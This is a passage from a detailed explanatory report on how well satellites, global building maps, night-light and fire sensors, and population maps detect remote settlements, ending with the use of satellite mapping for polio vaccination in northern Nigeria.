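Time of day also matters, because a satellite that always passes at the same hour misses most gaps in the cloud. *New generation geostationary satellite observations support seasonality in greenness* used data from a weather satellite that views the Amazon continuously from a fixed point above the equator. In February 2018, during the wet season, the satellite obtained an average of 23.6 clear views of each place between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., but only one at 10:30 a.m. and one at 1:30 p.m., when two older NASA satellites cross the region.

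Most high-resolution commercial satellites pass overhead at around 10:30 a.m., according to European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024). Four of Vantor's six newest satellites instead pass at varying times of day, which gives them more chances of a clear view. These four cover only latitudes between 45°N and 45°S, so most of Canada and Russia gets far fewer than the maximum of 15 visits a day.

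Zhou and colleagues found that the area north of about 75°N had more clear views than any other region between March and September, but no optical data in winter, when the sun is too low. Radar works in the dark and through cloud, so ICEYE's radars can watch a clearing or a riverbank in the wet season. But their short wavelength mostly reflects from the top of a forest, so they can't detect a house under the trees.

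### Who gets the pictures

Some places fall outside routine coverage. The plan in ESA's *Minimize Revisit and Coverage* includes continental land between 56°S and 83°N, islands larger than 100 km² and all European Union islands, so it could leave out a small, remote island. Planet does not image the oceans or the poles, and says that weather and occasional scheduling or orbit problems keep it from imaging all land.

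Past images are patchy too. Planet reached near-daily coverage only in 2017, and the Global Building Atlas used 2018 images wherever 2019 had no cloud-free ones. The archive of 0.5 m images depends largely on what earlier customers ordered, so a place no customer has asked for may have few sharp images or none.

More new satellites are going to governments. Seven European governments have bought their own systems from ICEYE, and Sweden's armed forces have a contract worth more than $100 million with Planet for satellites that Sweden will own. Researchers can apply to ESA for ICEYE images, including new ones taken to order, but a quota limits how many each project receives.

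Governments can also restrict what companies sell. A 1996 American law limits the resolution of images of Israel that American companies may sell, and in 2020 regulators eased the limit from 2 m to 0.4 m. In March 2025 the United States temporarily stopped giving Ukraine access to commercial satellite images. Such restrictions affect customers who depend on commercial images much more than governments with their own satellites.

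### How continuous the watch is

Companies increasingly promise near-continuous coverage of the whole Earth. Vantor, for example, used the phrase "real-time global monitoring" when it announced its planned fleets. Whether satellites already provide this depends on the size of the target. The table shows how long existing satellites need to survey all land outside the polar regions once in cloudless weather. The pixel counts are for the hut and person from the earlier calculations.

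| Target | Satellites and pixels across the target | Time for one survey |
|---|---|---|
| Storm or smoke plume several km wide | Weather satellites, several pixels | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Half-hectare clearing, about 70 m wide | Planet's Doves, 24 pixels | about 1 day |
| The same clearing | Sentinel-2, 7 pixels | 5 days |
| Hut 6 m wide | Planet's Doves, 2 pixels | about 1 day |
| The same hut | Vantor's whole fleet, 12 or more pixels | 21 days |
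| Standing person | Vantor's 30 cm satellites, fewer than 2 pixels | 43 days |

Only weather satellites provide nearly continuous coverage. Satellites can monitor clearings daily where the sky is clear, but only monthly or seasonally in the wettest forests. Huts are at the limit of what Planet's daily images can show, especially against a cluttered background. No fleet surveys the land for individual people often enough to be useful.

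An advertised revisit rate is the number of chances to photograph one place, at a favourable latitude, if the operator gives that place priority. It does not account for cloud, competing orders or the time between visits. In the longest ICEYE imaging mode that ESA lists, a satellite observes a place for 25 seconds. At an average of 20 hours between visits, the satellites would observe it less than 0.04% of the time.

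Long gaps between images matter little for a village that stays in one place for ten years, because even a survey that takes five months will photograph it many times. They matter much more for a temporary camp. If people occupy a camp for two weeks and a sharp survey reaches each place every 43 days, the survey has a 33% chance of passing over during their stay. The chance of getting a clear image is only about 10% if 30% of passes are clear. Detection is more likely if the camp leaves a mark large enough to show in the daily coarse images.

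## Accuracy tests of global settlement and building maps

In 2026, two groups of researchers checked the main global building maps against buildings that people had outlined by eye. Accuracy was high in towns and lower where buildings are small and scattered. This is partly because the filters that producers use to remove false detections can also remove isolated real buildings.

### How producers make the maps

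To make the Global Building Atlas, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025, *GlobalBuildingAtlas*) gathered about 800,000 images from Planet's Dove satellites and used only those with less than 10% cloud cover. They trained their software on building outlines that volunteers had drawn for OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and on a set of outlines for Chinese cities. These outlines covered 92 densely built areas. Another 15 regions of ocean, forest, desert and mountain served as examples of places without buildings.

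A neural network trained on these labels estimated the probability that each pixel belonged to a building, a step called segmentation, and the researchers kept pixels with a probability above 0.5. A second network cleaned up ragged shapes and separated neighbouring houses before software traced the outlines. Google publishes a confidence score with each outline, so users can set a stricter cut-off than Google's.

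Two other steps in the Atlas particularly affect remote settlements. Zhu and colleagues divided the Earth into cells 0.2° wide (about 22 km at the equator) and processed only those where an older map, the Global Urban Footprint, showed built-up land. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) reports that this older map had a recall of only 6% in one rural test area. If that recall held everywhere and the older map detected each building independently, a cell with 100 buildings would almost certainly be processed, but a cell with 10 would have only a 46% chance. After running the software, Zhu and colleagues also deleted every outline that was not on or near built-up land in WorldCover, a 10 m resolution land-cover map. This would remove real hamlets missing from WorldCover as well as false detections.

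These gaps matter less because only 0.14 billion of the Atlas's 2.75 billion outlines come from the researchers' own processing. The rest come from OpenStreetMap, Google, Microsoft and an East Asian collection. Google and Microsoft use similar methods on sharper images. However, Chamberlain and colleagues report that Microsoft left out areas where it thought it was unlikely to detect buildings, judging broadly by distance from roads and population centres.

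Overture Maps merges other collections. It gives priority to outlines that volunteers have drawn, then fills the gaps with Google's and Microsoft's.

The European Commission's Global Human Settlement Layer (GHSL) and the German Aerospace Center's World Settlement Footprint, two of the main settlement layers, map built-up cells instead of separate buildings. The German maps combine optical and radar images, on the assumption that settlements change less over time than other kinds of land. This assumption is reasonable for a town but less so for a seasonal camp.

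TEMPO, Microsoft's quarterly map, depends partly on the other maps. Glazer, Hacheme and colleagues (*TEMPO*, 2025) trained its network on labels from a yearly map that Google makes from Sentinel-2 images, and gave the network Overture's buildings as an extra input. Without this input, the network's error was about 3.5 times as high. The network therefore has less information about a village that Overture lacks, although the researchers tried to limit this problem by blanking out parts of the Overture input in half of the training samples.

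| Map | What it records | Images behind it | Dates of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Open Buildings | outlines | 0.5 m | not stated |
| Microsoft's footprints | outlines | 0.3 to 0.6 m | 2014 onwards |
| Overture | merged outlines | mixed | mixed |
| Global Building Atlas | merged outlines | 3 m for its own outlines | mostly 2019 for its own outlines |
| TEMPO | built-up share of each cell | 4.7 m | every quarter, 2018 to mid-2025 |
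| GHSL | built-up share of each cell | 10 m for the latest images | 1975 to 2018, with projections after that |
| World Settlement Footprint | settled or not, in 10 m cells | 10 m, with radar | every six months, 2016 to January 2026 |

### Scores in towns

*A comparative assessment of global building and settlement datasets*, by World Bank researchers, tested seven products in 135 places, many in poorer countries. The reference data came from volunteer mapping campaigns, World Bank projects and research groups. A mapped outline counted as correct if its overlap with a real building was at least half the total area the two covered (a quarter for one set of reference data). For settlement layers, the researchers compared cells 10 m or 100 m wide. The table gives medians across the study areas, so a row's F1 score can't be calculated exactly from its precision and recall.

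| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outlines** | | | |
| Overture | 72.0% | 92.6% | 0.786 |
| Global Building Atlas | 53.3% | 72.1% | 0.564 |
| 3D-GloBFP, a building map for about 2020 | 46.2% | 44.9% | 0.458 |
| **Cells 100 m wide** | | | |
| World Settlement Footprint | 88.8% | 97.4% | 0.904 |
| TEMPO | 70.3% | 99.5% | 0.821 |
| GHSL | 72.7% | 97.8% | 0.813 |
| Google's yearly map | 65.1% | 99.5% | 0.782 |

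The layers score higher in 100 m cells because that test is easier than matching building outlines. An outline has to fit its building, while a 100 m cell only has to contain at least 20 m² of building. The F1 score of the World Settlement Footprint falls to 0.568 in 10 m cells. The 100 m results are more relevant to someone who only wants to know whether a place has buildings.

A map can do well on one accuracy test and poorly on another. Zhu and colleagues compared the Atlas with official building data for 28 cities and found a matching outline for about 72% of buildings in the North American cities but only 5% in the South American ones. Yet when Lahrichi and colleagues compared the total building area in each cell, the Atlas did best in South America. Software working from 3 m images can merge crowded houses into one shape, which stops the outlines from matching but hardly changes the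 total area.

Overture's recall of 92.6% probably overstates how much it finds in places that volunteers have not mapped. Many of the benchmark's reference outlines come from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, and Overture includes OpenStreetMap, so the World Bank researchers warn that the two may share some data. Glazer and colleagues tested Overture at 59 sites where other researchers had drawn the buildings by hand from a series of satellite images. Its precision was 94% but its recall was only 44%, even though they compared cells about 38 m wide, an easier test than matching outlines. The sites were chosen to track fast urban growth, which probably lowered the recall because a merged collection tends to lack the newest houses.

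The World Bank benchmark covers cities, communities and municipalities, so it includes few places as remote as a hamlet several days' walk from a road. The researchers also dropped every outline smaller than 20 m² to remove drawing errors. This would exclude a round hut 5 m across, which covers just under 20 m². A hut 6 m wide covers 28 m² if round and 36 m² if square, which puts it in the benchmark's smallest size class, 20 to 40 m². Between 71% and 81% of the mapped outlines in that class matched no building in the reference data.

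The settlement layers generally did worst in 1 km squares with fewer than 20 buildings and best in those with more than 300. Most remote hamlets would fall in the lowest group.

### Africa and thinly settled land

Lahrichi and colleagues used a reference set with much more countryside. It consists of 128,000 satellite images, each about 225 m wide with a resolution of about 0.45 m, in which 30 analysts marked 1.49 million buildings. More than half of the images contain no buildings. The researchers compared the building area in each cell with the area on four global maps and calculated R², which is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for one that gives every cell the average value. The table shows how far each map over- or underestimated the total building area, with R² in brackets.

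| Where | TEMPO | Global Building Atlas | Overture | GHSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | −7% (0.84) | −12% (0.80) | −20% (0.72) | +24% (0.55) |
| Africa | +14% (0.76) | +2% (0.72) | +0.4% (0.62) | +131% (−0.37) |
| Asia | −11% (0.77) | −21% (0.70) | −37% (0.57) | +10% (0.59) |
| South America | −8% (0.89) | +2% (0.92) | −13% (0.85) | +8% (0.73) |
| Under 50 people per km² | −3% (0.79) | −12% (0.68) | −18% (0.66) | +37% (0.36) |
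| 1,500 or more people per km² | −13% (0.69) | −14% (0.64) | −25% (0.46) | +15% (0.41) |

GHSL's estimate of building area in Africa was more than double the true figure, and its negative R² means that assigning every African cell the average value would have been more accurate. A map can exaggerate the built-up area around towns and still leave out isolated houses, so GHSL may still miss some African hamlets. In the rural test area from 2017, an earlier version of GHSL had a recall of 4%, while a newer map based on individual buildings reached 84%.

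TEMPO was the most consistent of the four. It was slightly low in the most thinly settled cells, and its R² there was close to its R² in moderately settled ones. Isolated homes have little influence on either number. The 3% shortfall is a net figure, so overestimating the area of a farm can offset a missed hut. R² depends on squared errors, so large buildings carry most of the weight. Missing a 30 m² hut adds 900 to the sum of squared errors, while misjudging a 2,000 m² barn by 10% adds 40,000, about as much as missing 44 such huts in separate cells. Glazer and colleagues warn that TEMPO's tendency to miss small or isolated buildings puts traditional housing at a disadvantage.

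Lahrichi and colleagues sorted cells with a population map, so the thinly settled group can include both farmland in North America and hamlets in the Amazon. A good average for the group could hide a poor result for the hamlets.

### How far the maps disagree

No African country has an openly available national set of official building outlines, so researchers there often compare building maps with each other. Chamberlain and colleagues compared the versions available in January 2023 from Google, Microsoft, OpenStreetMap and Ecopia, a company whose African outlines are mainly for humanitarian work. In the Ethiopian state of Oromia, Google had mapped 14.8 million buildings, Ecopia 13.2 million and Microsoft 2.2 million. Microsoft had no buildings for Kinshasa, one of the largest cities in Africa. Google's collection lacked some countries and regions, often ones in conflict.

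To measure overlap, they divided the continent into cells about 100 m wide. For each pair of maps, they counted the cells where both had a building and divided by the number where at least one did. The result, the Jaccard coefficient, is 1 if the maps have buildings in exactly the same cells and 0 if no cell has a building in both. Google and Ecopia agreed best, with a median of 0.60 across countries. If both maps marked the same number of cells, each would contain 75% of the other's. Comparisons with Microsoft had a median of 0.33, which on the same assumption means that each map contained about half of the other's cells.

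Pairs of company maps agreed less in rural areas. In southern Africa, their median agreement was 0.94 in urban centres and 0.65 in rural areas. The maps also differed in their share of rural buildings. In the median country, half of Ecopia's buildings were in rural areas, compared with 44% of Google's and 38% of Microsoft's.

The overlap between Google's and Ecopia's maps can be used to roughly estimate what both miss. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. If the two maps' misses were independent and neither map had false buildings, a 75% overlap would mean that each had found 75% of the built-up cells, and about 6% would be missing from both. Differences in coverage, image dates and false buildings reduce the overlap, which makes this estimate too high. But the misses are not independent. Both companies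 run similar software on similar images, so a hut under branches is likely to be missing from both maps, and the estimate may be much too low for such huts.

### False buildings in empty country

Zhu and colleagues report that their software detected false buildings in places including cloud, snow, water and forest. Bare rocks and dry tree crowns can also resemble small pale roofs from above. Rocks and trees are present whether or not anyone lives nearby, so a map of individual buildings becomes less precise as settlement thins out, as the 1 km tiles did in the earlier calculation for the whole Earth. The table assumes that the software finds 90% of real buildings everywhere and adds one false building per square kilometre.

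| Real buildings per km² | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.6% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 47% | 0.62 |
| 1 in every 10 km² | 8% | 0.15 |

The F1 score falls sharply from the first row to the last, even though the software is equally good at finding houses in both. A low score in thinly settled country therefore does not necessarily mean that a map misses more of the houses there. Some of the decline that the World Bank researchers measured probably has this cause, and some comes from small huts being harder to see.

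Map producers remove false detections with rules about where and when buildings are likely to occur. TEMPO's rules are the best documented. Glazer and colleagues compare four quarters and delete any building that appears in only one. They also delete buildings above 5,100 m and those on ground that a global water map marks as permanently or seasonally flooded. At the 59 test sites, these steps raised precision from 73% to 86% and lowered recall from 92% to 84%. The rules would delete a camp that stood for only one quarter or a house on stilts over a floodplain.

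Such filters are sensible for most users, because nearly all buildings stand near other buildings and stay where they are. But many of the most isolated people live in lone buildings or move their dwellings. Someone looking for them could find more in the same satellite images than the published maps show by leaving out the filters. This would produce many more false alarms, so each detection would need checking in a sharper image.

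### Old images

A building map is only as current as its images. Ecopia's collection is based on images taken between 2005 and 2020, and it is the only one of the four African collections that dates each building. Microsoft's global collection used images from 2014 to 2022. If a farming group builds a new village every ten years, a map based on seven-year-old images would show the wrong site 70% of the time, marking the abandoned village and missing the inhabited one.

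Differences in date between the maps and the reference data also distort the tests. The World Bank researchers first compared the World Settlement Footprint for January 2026 with reference data that were often older, so houses built in between counted as false positives. When they used the version closest in date to each reference image, the F1 score rose by 0.060 on average and by 0.351 in one area. Lahrichi and colleagues had the same problem with reference images from 2010 to 2020, and note that the mismatch favours the Global Building Atlas over TEMPO, whose map dates from 2023.

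Frequent updates help maps capture new settlements. TEMPO shows the growth of Camp Métché in eastern Chad, which was founded in late 2023 and houses tens of thousands of refugees from Sudan. However, Microsoft has published global TEMPO maps for only two dates, late 2020 and late 2023. Abandonment is harder to detect, as in Borno, and Glazer and colleagues had trouble distinguishing the loss of buildings from seasonal changes in the images.

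### People missing from population maps

Gridded population maps have a different source of error because they start from a census. Láng-Ritter and colleagues reported that such maps undercounted people at 307 reservoir sites. The finding led to headlines about billions of uncounted people, but other researchers have since disputed it.

Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted*, argue that most of the missing people are in the wrong place on the map. When software overlooks a hamlet, the mapping method typically assigns its residents to the nearest larger settlement. The district total stays right, but a valley that a dam will flood appears empty on the map. They also object that Láng-Ritter's team used population maps for about ten years before each dam was finished, although residents sometimes leave much earlier. Work on one German reservoir took almost 30 years, and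 the settlements in its path were bought up soon after it began. Another German reservoir displaced about 13 people, so an error of a few people is a large percentage.

The choice of sites also matters, since 203 of the 307 are in China. Excluding those sites changes the ranking of the maps but hardly affects the overall result. GRUMP's undercount shrinks from 67% to 12%, while that of WorldPop, a map made at the University of Southampton, grows from 53% to 71%.

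WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* describes a second reply, by Uhl and colleagues. They found that the differences largely disappear when the comparison includes land up to 5 km beyond the reservoirs. They add that the maps handle flooded or demolished villages badly, which makes reservoirs an unusually hard test. Neither reply is fully independent, because several contributors work for organisations that produced the maps and one member of Koebe's group has also worked at WorldPop. However, the 5 km result is specific enough for other researchers to check. Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study* now includes a note from Láng-Ritter's team accepting that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted.

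A similar error appears around cities. According to *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025), GHS-POP puts too many people in the centres of Mexican metropolitan areas and too few in the outlying parts.

An error of 5 km could send a vaccination team to the wrong village. It would matter much less to someone with satellite images, because a circle 5 km in radius covers 79 km², less than a typical high-resolution scene. The population maps are more misleading about people whom no census has reached. Mapmakers divide up a census total, so anyone missing from the total is also missing from the map, even if their house is plainly visible.

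### Forest

Neither of the 2026 benchmarks reports results for deep forest or for the territories of uncontacted people. Lahrichi and colleagues' images include rural land on every inhabited continent except Europe, but the analysts could mark only buildings they could see. A house hidden by a tree crown is therefore missing from both the reference data and the map, and the test does not count it as an error. Zhu and colleagues had no reference data for Africa and tested only cities elsewhere. Their training data included forest mainly as an example of land without buildings.

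Even the total number of buildings in the world is uncertain. The United Nations has estimated 4 billion, while Zhu and colleagues estimated between 2.64 and 2.97 billion. They compared the number of buildings on their map with the true number in the test cities, then adjusted the total for each continent. This method assumes that the map is as complete in the countryside as in those cities, so it cannot measure how many rural houses are missing.

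Koebe and colleagues report that settlement maps of Colombia performed poorly on small rural settlements, especially in the Amazon forest. Vaccination teams in Nigeria and Pakistan have checked settlement maps on the ground, but nobody can safely do this among people who avoid contact.

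## Electric light and fire seen at night

The building maps all start from images of roofs, but satellites can also detect people by their lamps and fires, and they cover nearly the whole Earth every night. A detected lamp or fire is good evidence of people. Detecting none is much weaker evidence that a place is uninhabited, because the sensors miss most of the light and heat from households without mains electricity.

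### How satellites measure night light

Most night-light research uses VIIRS, a sensor on three American weather satellites. One of its channels, the Day/Night Band, was designed to show forecasters clouds by moonlight, but it also detects the lights of towns. It records wavelengths from green to near-infrared in a swath 3,000 km wide, enough to cover the Earth every night. Each pixel is about 750 m wide. Mapmakers usually publish the data on a grid of cells about 500 m wide, but the finer grid adds no detail.

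Lamps are extremely faint from orbit, so the sensor adds up several readings of the same patch of ground as the satellite moves. Its specification requires it to reliably register 3 nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian (nW), a measure of how much light leaves a patch of ground in a given direction. *Illuminating the Capabilities of the Suomi National Polar-Orbiting Partnership* (2013) puts the sensor's noise much lower, at about 0.05 nW directly below the satellite and 0.2 nW at the edge of the swath, and reports that it can detect a single isolated street lamp. *Estimating global economic well-being with unlit settlements* (McCallum, Kyba and colleagues, 2022) mentions a test in which 12 street lights in a German field showed up clearly.

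A single night's image also contains moonlight, cloud, lightning and fires. To make a yearly map, Elvidge, Baugh and colleagues discarded moonlit and cloudy observations, averaged the rest and left out cells no brighter than the natural glow around them (*VIIRS night-time lights*, 2017). On their 2015 map, the most common brightness among lit cells is 1.4 nW. About 90 times fewer cells have a brightness of 1 nW, probably because of the sensor's limits, so in practice a place has to average roughly 1 nW to appear on the map.

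A village would need about 500 small solar lamps shining outdoors in the same pixel to reach that level. One pixel covers about 0.55 km², so 1 nW corresponds to about 17 watts of light escaping upwards, if it scatters evenly. The estimate assumes that each lamp gives 100 lumens, or about a third of a watt of light, and that a tenth of this escapes upwards after reflecting off the ground.

The lamps also have to be on when the satellite passes, at about 01:30 local time. *Multi-faceted light pollution modelling* (2025) gives a range of 00:30 to 02:30, when artificial light is usually at its dimmest. The satellite will not record a lamp that is lit at dusk and put out at nine. An earlier pass would be of limited help, since McCallum and colleagues think that small scattered villages in poorer countries, which rely on off-grid lamps, would probably be too dim in the evening as well.

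The yearly maps also leave out firelight. Elvidge and colleagues remove unusually bright nights from each cell's record, mainly to exclude burning vegetation. To check that this did not delete towns and villages in Australia, they compared the affected cells with the LandScan population map. The check is reassuring for places LandScan includes, but it can't detect whether the filter removed light from people LandScan had missed.

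### Settlements with no detectable light

McCallum and colleagues laid the 2015 night-light map over that year's World Settlement Footprint, a German map of built-up land, and added up the built-up area in cells with no light. Worldwide, 19% of settlement area was dark. The share was 39% in Africa and 23% in Asia, and for rural settlements alone it was 65% in Africa and 40% in Asia. These are almost certainly shares of each continent's own settlement area, because the two rural figures add up to more than 100%. The abstract, however, reads as if Africa held 39% of all the dark settlement area in the world.

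The 19% could be too high or too low. The late overpass makes some lit villages look dark, and a single petrol station can make every house in its cell count as lit. The settlement map often missed huts, tents, thatched houses and buildings under dense vegetation. Most of these probably had no electric light, so a complete map would have added mainly dark settlements.

In poorer countries, darkness was a sign of poverty. McCallum and colleagues classified places in 49 countries as poorer, average or richer with 87% accuracy, using only the share of settlement area that was dark. In Europe, 16% of settlement area was dark, which they attributed partly to isolated farmhouses and to communities that dim or switch off their lights at night.

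A later project counted people instead of area. According to the University of Michigan, a 2024 analysis of up to 3,000 nights of data found 1.18 billion people in the developing world living in places with no statistical sign of electricity use, far more than the official number without access. The United Nations Development Programme reports that 447 million people do not use electricity even though official records count them as having it, perhaps because of power cuts or broken equipment. The researchers could count these people only because they already knew from other data, including daytime images, where the settlements were.

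### Changes since 2015

The 2015 figures are now out of date, and some of the dark villages have since gained electric light. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Satellite imagery reveals increasing volatility in human night-time activity*, analysed 1.16 million daily images and found that the world's artificial light grew by a net 16% between 2014 and 2022. Much of sub-Saharan Africa brightened strongly as development reached unlit regions. But they excluded land that stayed dark throughout and ignored changes smaller than 1 nW, so they would miss a village that got its first few solar lamps. Progress on electrification has also slowed. ESMAP's *Access to Electricity* estimates that reaching everyone by 2030 would require access to rise by 1.3 percentage points a year, more than three times the latest rate.

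Anyone who repeats the 2015 comparison with newer data has to allow for a rise in the background level of the yearly maps. Caravaggio, Di Renzo and Sonzogno (2026), in *Place-Based Policy from Space*, counted 25% more Italian cells at or above 1 nW in 2022 than in 2013. About two-thirds of the increase came in a single step between 2016 and 2017, when the background level rose. *A high-resolution gridded dataset to assess electrification in sub-Saharan Africa* corrects for this problem with a noise cut-off 40% higher for 2018 than for 2014, because even large lakes had begun to show a faint glow. Without such a correction, some villages would wrongly appear to have gained electricity.

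Sharper sensors can detect smaller lit places. A lamp sends the same amount of light towards a satellite whatever the pixel size, but a smaller pixel covers less of the dark ground around the lamp. In principle, a lone lamp stands out 5,600 times as strongly in a 10 m pixel as in a 750 m pixel, though the sharper sensor's own noise reduces that advantage.

*Assessing the Ability of Luojia 1-01 Imagery to Detect Feeble Nighttime Lights* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested a Chinese satellite with 130 m pixels around the Three Gorges reservoir. The satellite detected lit places as small as 0.02 km², compared with 0.3 km² for VIIRS. Both sensors detected only a few of the 248 villages tested, though most of the villages probably had electricity.

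SDGSAT-1, a Chinese satellite launched in 2021, records night light at 40 m resolution in colour and 10 m in black and white. EU Space's *Looking at the Earth after dark* describes the first yearly maps made from its images, which the European team behind GHSL published in 2026. Moonlight on cloud or snow can outshine a town, so for each spot the team's software looks for the image with the clearest structure rather than the brightest one. The maps cover 120,000 km² of northern Italy, a densely lit region, so they give little idea of how well the method would work on a remote village.

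For a village without mains power, 10 m pixels might reveal a few outdoor lamps or separate the village from the glow of a nearby town, but they add nothing if the village has no lamps or the lamps are off. So far, the sharper images have been useful for finding dark areas within lit ones. In *Capturing the Urban Divide in Nighttime Light Images*, Abascal, Kuffer and Kyba (2026) combined such images with fieldwork in informal settlements in African cities. They conclude that global data sets based on VIIRS wrongly show many of these cities as fully electrified.

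### Detecting fires by their heat

VIIRS also has channels that detect fire, as does MODIS, an older NASA sensor. At wavelengths near 4 micrometres, a fire at 1,000 kelvin (K), or about 730°C, radiates roughly 10,000 times as much as the same area of ground on a warm night. Near 11 micrometres it radiates only about 30 times as much. The software therefore looks for pixels that are unusually bright near 4 micrometres, compared both with their brightness near 11 micrometres and with neighbouring pixels. VIIRS uses 375 m pixels and MODIS uses 1 km pixels.

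Physics gives a rough idea of the smallest fire each sensor can detect. The table shows how much warmer a pixel appears at the shorter wavelength when it contains a fire at 1,000 K and the rest of the ground is at 22°C. The figures assume a clear sky, nothing overhead and a fire that radiates perfectly, so real fires usually produce a weaker signal.

| Burning area | VIIRS (375 m pixels) | MODIS (1 km pixels) | Imaginary sensor (50 m pixels) |
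|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking fire, 0.25 m² | 0.4 K | under 0.1 K | 17 K |
| Bonfire, 1 m² | 1.6 K | 0.1 K | 42 K |
| 7.5 m² of flame | 10 K | 1 K | over 100 K |
| Half-hectare garden with 1% in flame, 50 m² | 39 K | 6 K | over 100 K |

Fire-detection software has to ignore small temperature differences, because rivers and bare rock stay warmer than forest at night. If the threshold is a 10 K rise, VIIRS needs about 7.5 m² of flame to detect a fire, and MODIS needs about 80 m². About 30 cooking fires would have to burn in the open at the same time, within one pixel, to trigger a VIIRS alert.

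A burning garden clearing is well above the VIIRS detection threshold even when only 1% of it is in flame. It is also more likely than a cooking fire to be alight when the satellite passes, at about 13:30 and 01:30. People burn clearings when the felled wood is dry, often over several hours. Most cooking fires have gone out or burned down to embers by 01:30. The fires that satellites have recorded at uncontacted villages are therefore almost certainly burning gardens.

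The published fire data may leave out some weak fires at night. *Systematic Absence of Low-Confidence Nighttime Fire Detections in VIIRS Active Fire Product* (2025) reports that the VIIRS files contain no low-confidence detections at night, although earlier studies found them in MODIS data. It infers from the output that the software rejects night-time pixels that appear cooler than about 295 K (22°C). The absence may have a simpler explanation, because sun glare is one reason to doubt a daytime detection and doesn't occur at night. Such a rule would affect only fires near the threshold, and a cooking fire is far below it.

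Newer satellites such as FireSat, which are meant to catch wildfires while they are small, could make cooking fires closer to gardens in how easily they are detected. In the table, a sensor with 50 m pixels would register a cooking fire as a rise of 17 K, above the 10 K threshold. That is a best case, because many people cook under a roof or under trees, and either can block most of the heat. Alerts at this level would be nearly useless in settled country, where every village lights many small fires each evening, but much more informative in a forest thought to be uninhabited.

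A fire alert doesn't show whether a person lit the fire, or who it was. Lightning, loggers and ranchers also start fires. VIIRS locates a fire only to within a few hundred metres. The alert that led to the missing Yanomami group was useful because people were already looking for them.

### What darkness implies about habitation

A steady light usually comes from people or their machinery. The main exceptions are gas flares at oil and gas fields. Elvidge and colleagues identified flares at more than 12,000 sites in 2015, some of which have few residents. On the 2015 map, 1,475 cells are brighter than Las Vegas, and most of them are probably flares.

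A place can become darker at night without losing population. According to the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, light in France fell by 33% between 2014 and 2022, mainly because of more efficient lamps and efforts to save energy and reduce light pollution. In Venezuela it fell by more than 26% as the economy and the power grid decayed. A catastrophe that shut down power grids would darken most inhabited places at once, whether or not anyone there had survived.

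Where electric light is more common, darkness at night is stronger evidence that a place is uninhabited. Suppose that one rural cell in ten contains buildings, and that empty cells are always dark. If 16% of built-up cells are dark, as in Europe in 2015, a dark cell has a 1.7% chance of containing buildings, down from 10%. If 65% are dark, as McCallum and colleagues found for rural Africa, the chance is 6.7%. Where nobody has electric light, it stays at 10%.

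## Settlements found for polio vaccination in Nigeria and Pakistan

Polio campaigns test settlement maps more severely than comparisons with satellite images do, because vaccinators have to visit each settlement. If a map omits an inhabited place, a vaccinator may come across it, or a child there may catch polio.

### Settlements missing from hand-drawn maps

Polio mostly affects children under five and can paralyse them for life, and in a campaign vaccinators go from house to house giving drops to every child of that age. Local planners first write a microplan, which lists the settlements in a ward (Nigeria's smallest administrative unit) and assigns teams to them. Official maps rarely showed ward boundaries, so Nigerian planners used to draw their own maps. *Examining the value of satellite data in halting transmission of polio* (Borowitz, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that these maps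 left out hamlets and nomads' homes and misplaced other settlements.

Surveyors who checked each campaign used the same maps as the vaccinators, so they never visited the missing settlements. Suppose a ward has 10,000 young children, 1,000 of them in unmapped hamlets, and vaccinators reach 85% of the rest. Surveyors would report 85% coverage, but the true figure would be 76.5%, below the 80% that the programme needed to stop transmission.

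According to *Outside the box* (2020), by the mapping organisation GRID3, officials driving through Gangara Ward in Nigeria's Katsina State during a vaccination campaign noticed that the settlements they passed did not match the ward's map. They visited 25 settlements that were on the map, recorded their names and coordinates, and laid these over Google Earth images. The map put some settlements in the wrong place and left out others that were visible in the images. The same check found faulty maps in all the northern areas with outbreaks. Some unmapped settlements had as many as 1,000 people and had gone years without a visit from a vaccination team. GRID3 grew out of the project that followed.

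### Mapping eight northern states

In December 2011, Nigeria's primary health care agency and its partners, including the Gates Foundation, funded new maps of eight northern states. Inuwa Barau and three colleagues describe the work in *Improving polio vaccination coverage in Nigeria through the use of geographic information* (2014).

Analysts marked every hamlet, small settlement and built-up area they could see in recent high-resolution images from DigitalGlobe (now Vantor). A machine-learning model later did much of this work. *Supporting Polio eradication through the use of geographic information systems* (Vouillamoz, 2018) gives the size classes as fewer than 20 residences for a hamlet, 20 to 100 for a small settlement and more than 100 for a built-up area. By 2018 the database held more than 60,000 clusters of hamlets, 24,000 small settlements and 11,000 built-up areas.

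Vaccinators need to know each village's name and ward, which images don't show. Field teams therefore visited the marked places with local guides and GPS phones, and ward leaders reviewed the draft maps. Software then drew ward boundaries by assigning each patch of ground to the ward of the nearest settlement. To estimate population, field workers counted people in sample neighbourhoods of each type, and modellers extended the results to the rest of the map.

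The first maps were ready in July 2012, and all eight states had them by December 2013. They covered 2,238 wards and added more than 3,000 settlements that no earlier map had shown. By one estimate, about 5% of the places on a typical ward map had only a computer-generated name because nobody on the ward's planning team knew of them, though people in neighbouring villages presumably did.

Barau and colleagues report that the new microplans included all settlements. However, the microplans could include only settlements that analysts had seen in the images or that local people had mentioned, so this is not a measure of recall. Conditions for spotting settlements were favourable, though, because much of northern Nigeria is dry and has few trees.

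### Tracking the vaccinators

The new maps also let supervisors check where vaccinators had been. In Nigeria's Vaccination Tracking System, each team carries a phone that records its position every two minutes. *Tracking Vaccination Teams During Polio Campaigns in Northern Nigeria* (Touray, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes how the system decides whether a place was visited. Software divides towns into squares 50 m wide and draws a circle around each smaller settlement, with a radius of 75 m for a village and 50 m for a hamlet. A square or circle counts as visited if a team's phone records at least one position inside it between 5 a.m. and 6 p.m. In towns and villages, the team must also be moving at less than 1 m per second, which excludes people driving past.

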